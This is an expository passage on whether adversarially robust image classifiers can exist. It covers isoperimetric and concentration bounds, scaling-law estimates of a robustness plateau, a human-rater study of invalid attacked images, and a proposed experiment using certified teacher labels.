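Robust classifiers for new images may not exist, because the classes may overlap in ways that samples don't show. Some arguments that errors are unavoidable rely on concentration of measure, which means that in a high-dimensional space, almost all the mass tends to lie close to even a small region.

For a Gaussian class, the isoperimetric inequality makes this exact. Among all regions with the same probability, a half-space gains the least when it expands by ε. So if a classifier errs on a share α of a class with standard deviation σ in every direction, its error on that class under an ℓ2 attack is at least

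Q( Q⁻¹(α) − ε/σ ),

where Q⁻¹(α) is the value z at which Q(z) = α. An ordinary error of 1% becomes at least 50% at a budget of 2.33σ. In 3,072 dimensions, a typical input is about 55σ from the class mean, so the attacker has to move inputs by only about 4% of that distance.

Dohmatob (2019), in *Limits on Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, calls his result of this type the Strong No Free Lunch Theorem. Mahloujifar and colleagues have a related result, and both results cover other distributions in which small regions expand quickly.

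Isoperimetric bounds are calculated from a classifier's ordinary error, while transport bounds are calculated from the two class distributions. An isoperimetric bound is therefore 0 when the classifier's ordinary error is 0, even if R* is positive. For the two Gaussians with means −1 and 1, the methods agree at ε = 0.5, where the isoperimetric bound calculated from the lowest ordinary error equals R*.

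Concentration therefore explains how a few ordinary mistakes can become many under attack, but not why the classifier makes those mistakes, which a better one might avoid.

It is also unclear how concentrated real images are. Bubeck and colleagues describe a model by Fawzi and colleagues in which a generator turns a Gaussian code into an image. If changing the code by one unit changes the image by at most L, no classifier can resist image changes of order L. But people seem to classify photographs robustly, so Bubeck and colleagues suggest that L may be too large for the result to limit robustness to perturbations of ordinary size.

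### Images that no longer fit their labels

Bartoldson and colleagues looked for limits by measuring how errors fall as networks and datasets grow. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic images and fitted the loss under attack to the formula

L = A/N^a + B/D^b + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of images and E is the loss that remains when both are unlimited. They let B and E depend on the quality of the synthetic images. With perfect synthetic data and unlimited computation, the fit predicts that accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack of 8/255 levels off near 90%. Getting close to that level would take about 10^30 operations, compared with somewhat more than 10^21 for their best network.

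To find out what might cause the plateau, the researchers examined the 2,629 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three of the researchers and GPT-4 tried to label the attacked versions. The people were correct about 64% of the time on average, roughly 25% below their accuracy on the same images before the attack.

The team counted an image as valid if at least two of the four raters labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this test, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most of the raters chose the same wrong class. Most of the others showed no clear object.

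Assuming people would label all the remaining test images correctly, their average accuracy would be 90.5%, close to the predicted plateau. The match may be a coincidence. The study used only three human raters, and the attack targeted a network instead of human vision, so the figure does not measure people's adversarial risk. The plateau is also extrapolated from one family of networks and one training method, and a different method might level off at a different accuracy.

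Invalid images account for only 28% of this network's errors. Removing them from the test raises its accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%. The other 1,902 errors are on images the raters could still recognise.

Invalid images can also be evidence of overlap between the classes. Suppose an attack makes a photograph of a horse look like a deer. If the population includes a real photograph of a deer within the budget of the altered image, the two photographs conflict, even if the dataset contains no such deer. But the altered image may look like a deer to people and still be outside the budget of every real photograph of a deer. A classifier could then label it as a horse without making an error elsewhere.

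### An experiment to separate the explanations

Most of these explanations can be true at once. Classes may overlap slightly while networks also merge useful features and learn from too few examples. These causes are hard to separate in tests on ordinary photographs because R* is unknown, so an experiment needs a population for which R* is known to be 0.

One way to build such a population is to start with a trained network, the teacher, whose predictions a verification method can certify at some budget. The teacher labels many synthetic images, and the experimenter keeps only those whose labels the method certifies. The teacher has an adversarial risk of 0 on these images, so neither overlap nor a lack of capacity can explain errors by new networks of the same design. The experimenter can then train such networks on increasing numbers of these images and attack them on both training images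 and new ones.

| Outcome | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Many errors on training images | Training fails to find a solution that the network can represent |
| Few errors on training images, and errors on new images that fall with more data | Too few examples |
| Few errors on either, although the same design fails on photographs | Overlap between the photographed classes, or a robust rule that the design cannot represent |

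In the last case, training wider networks on photographs would help to distinguish the two possibilities. If the extra width removes errors on new photographs, the original design was too restrictive. If the errors remain, overlap becomes more likely, though they could also remain because the computation is hard. Selecting certified images also makes the task easier than classifying ordinary photographs, so success on them would not prove that the same training method can reach R* on real images.
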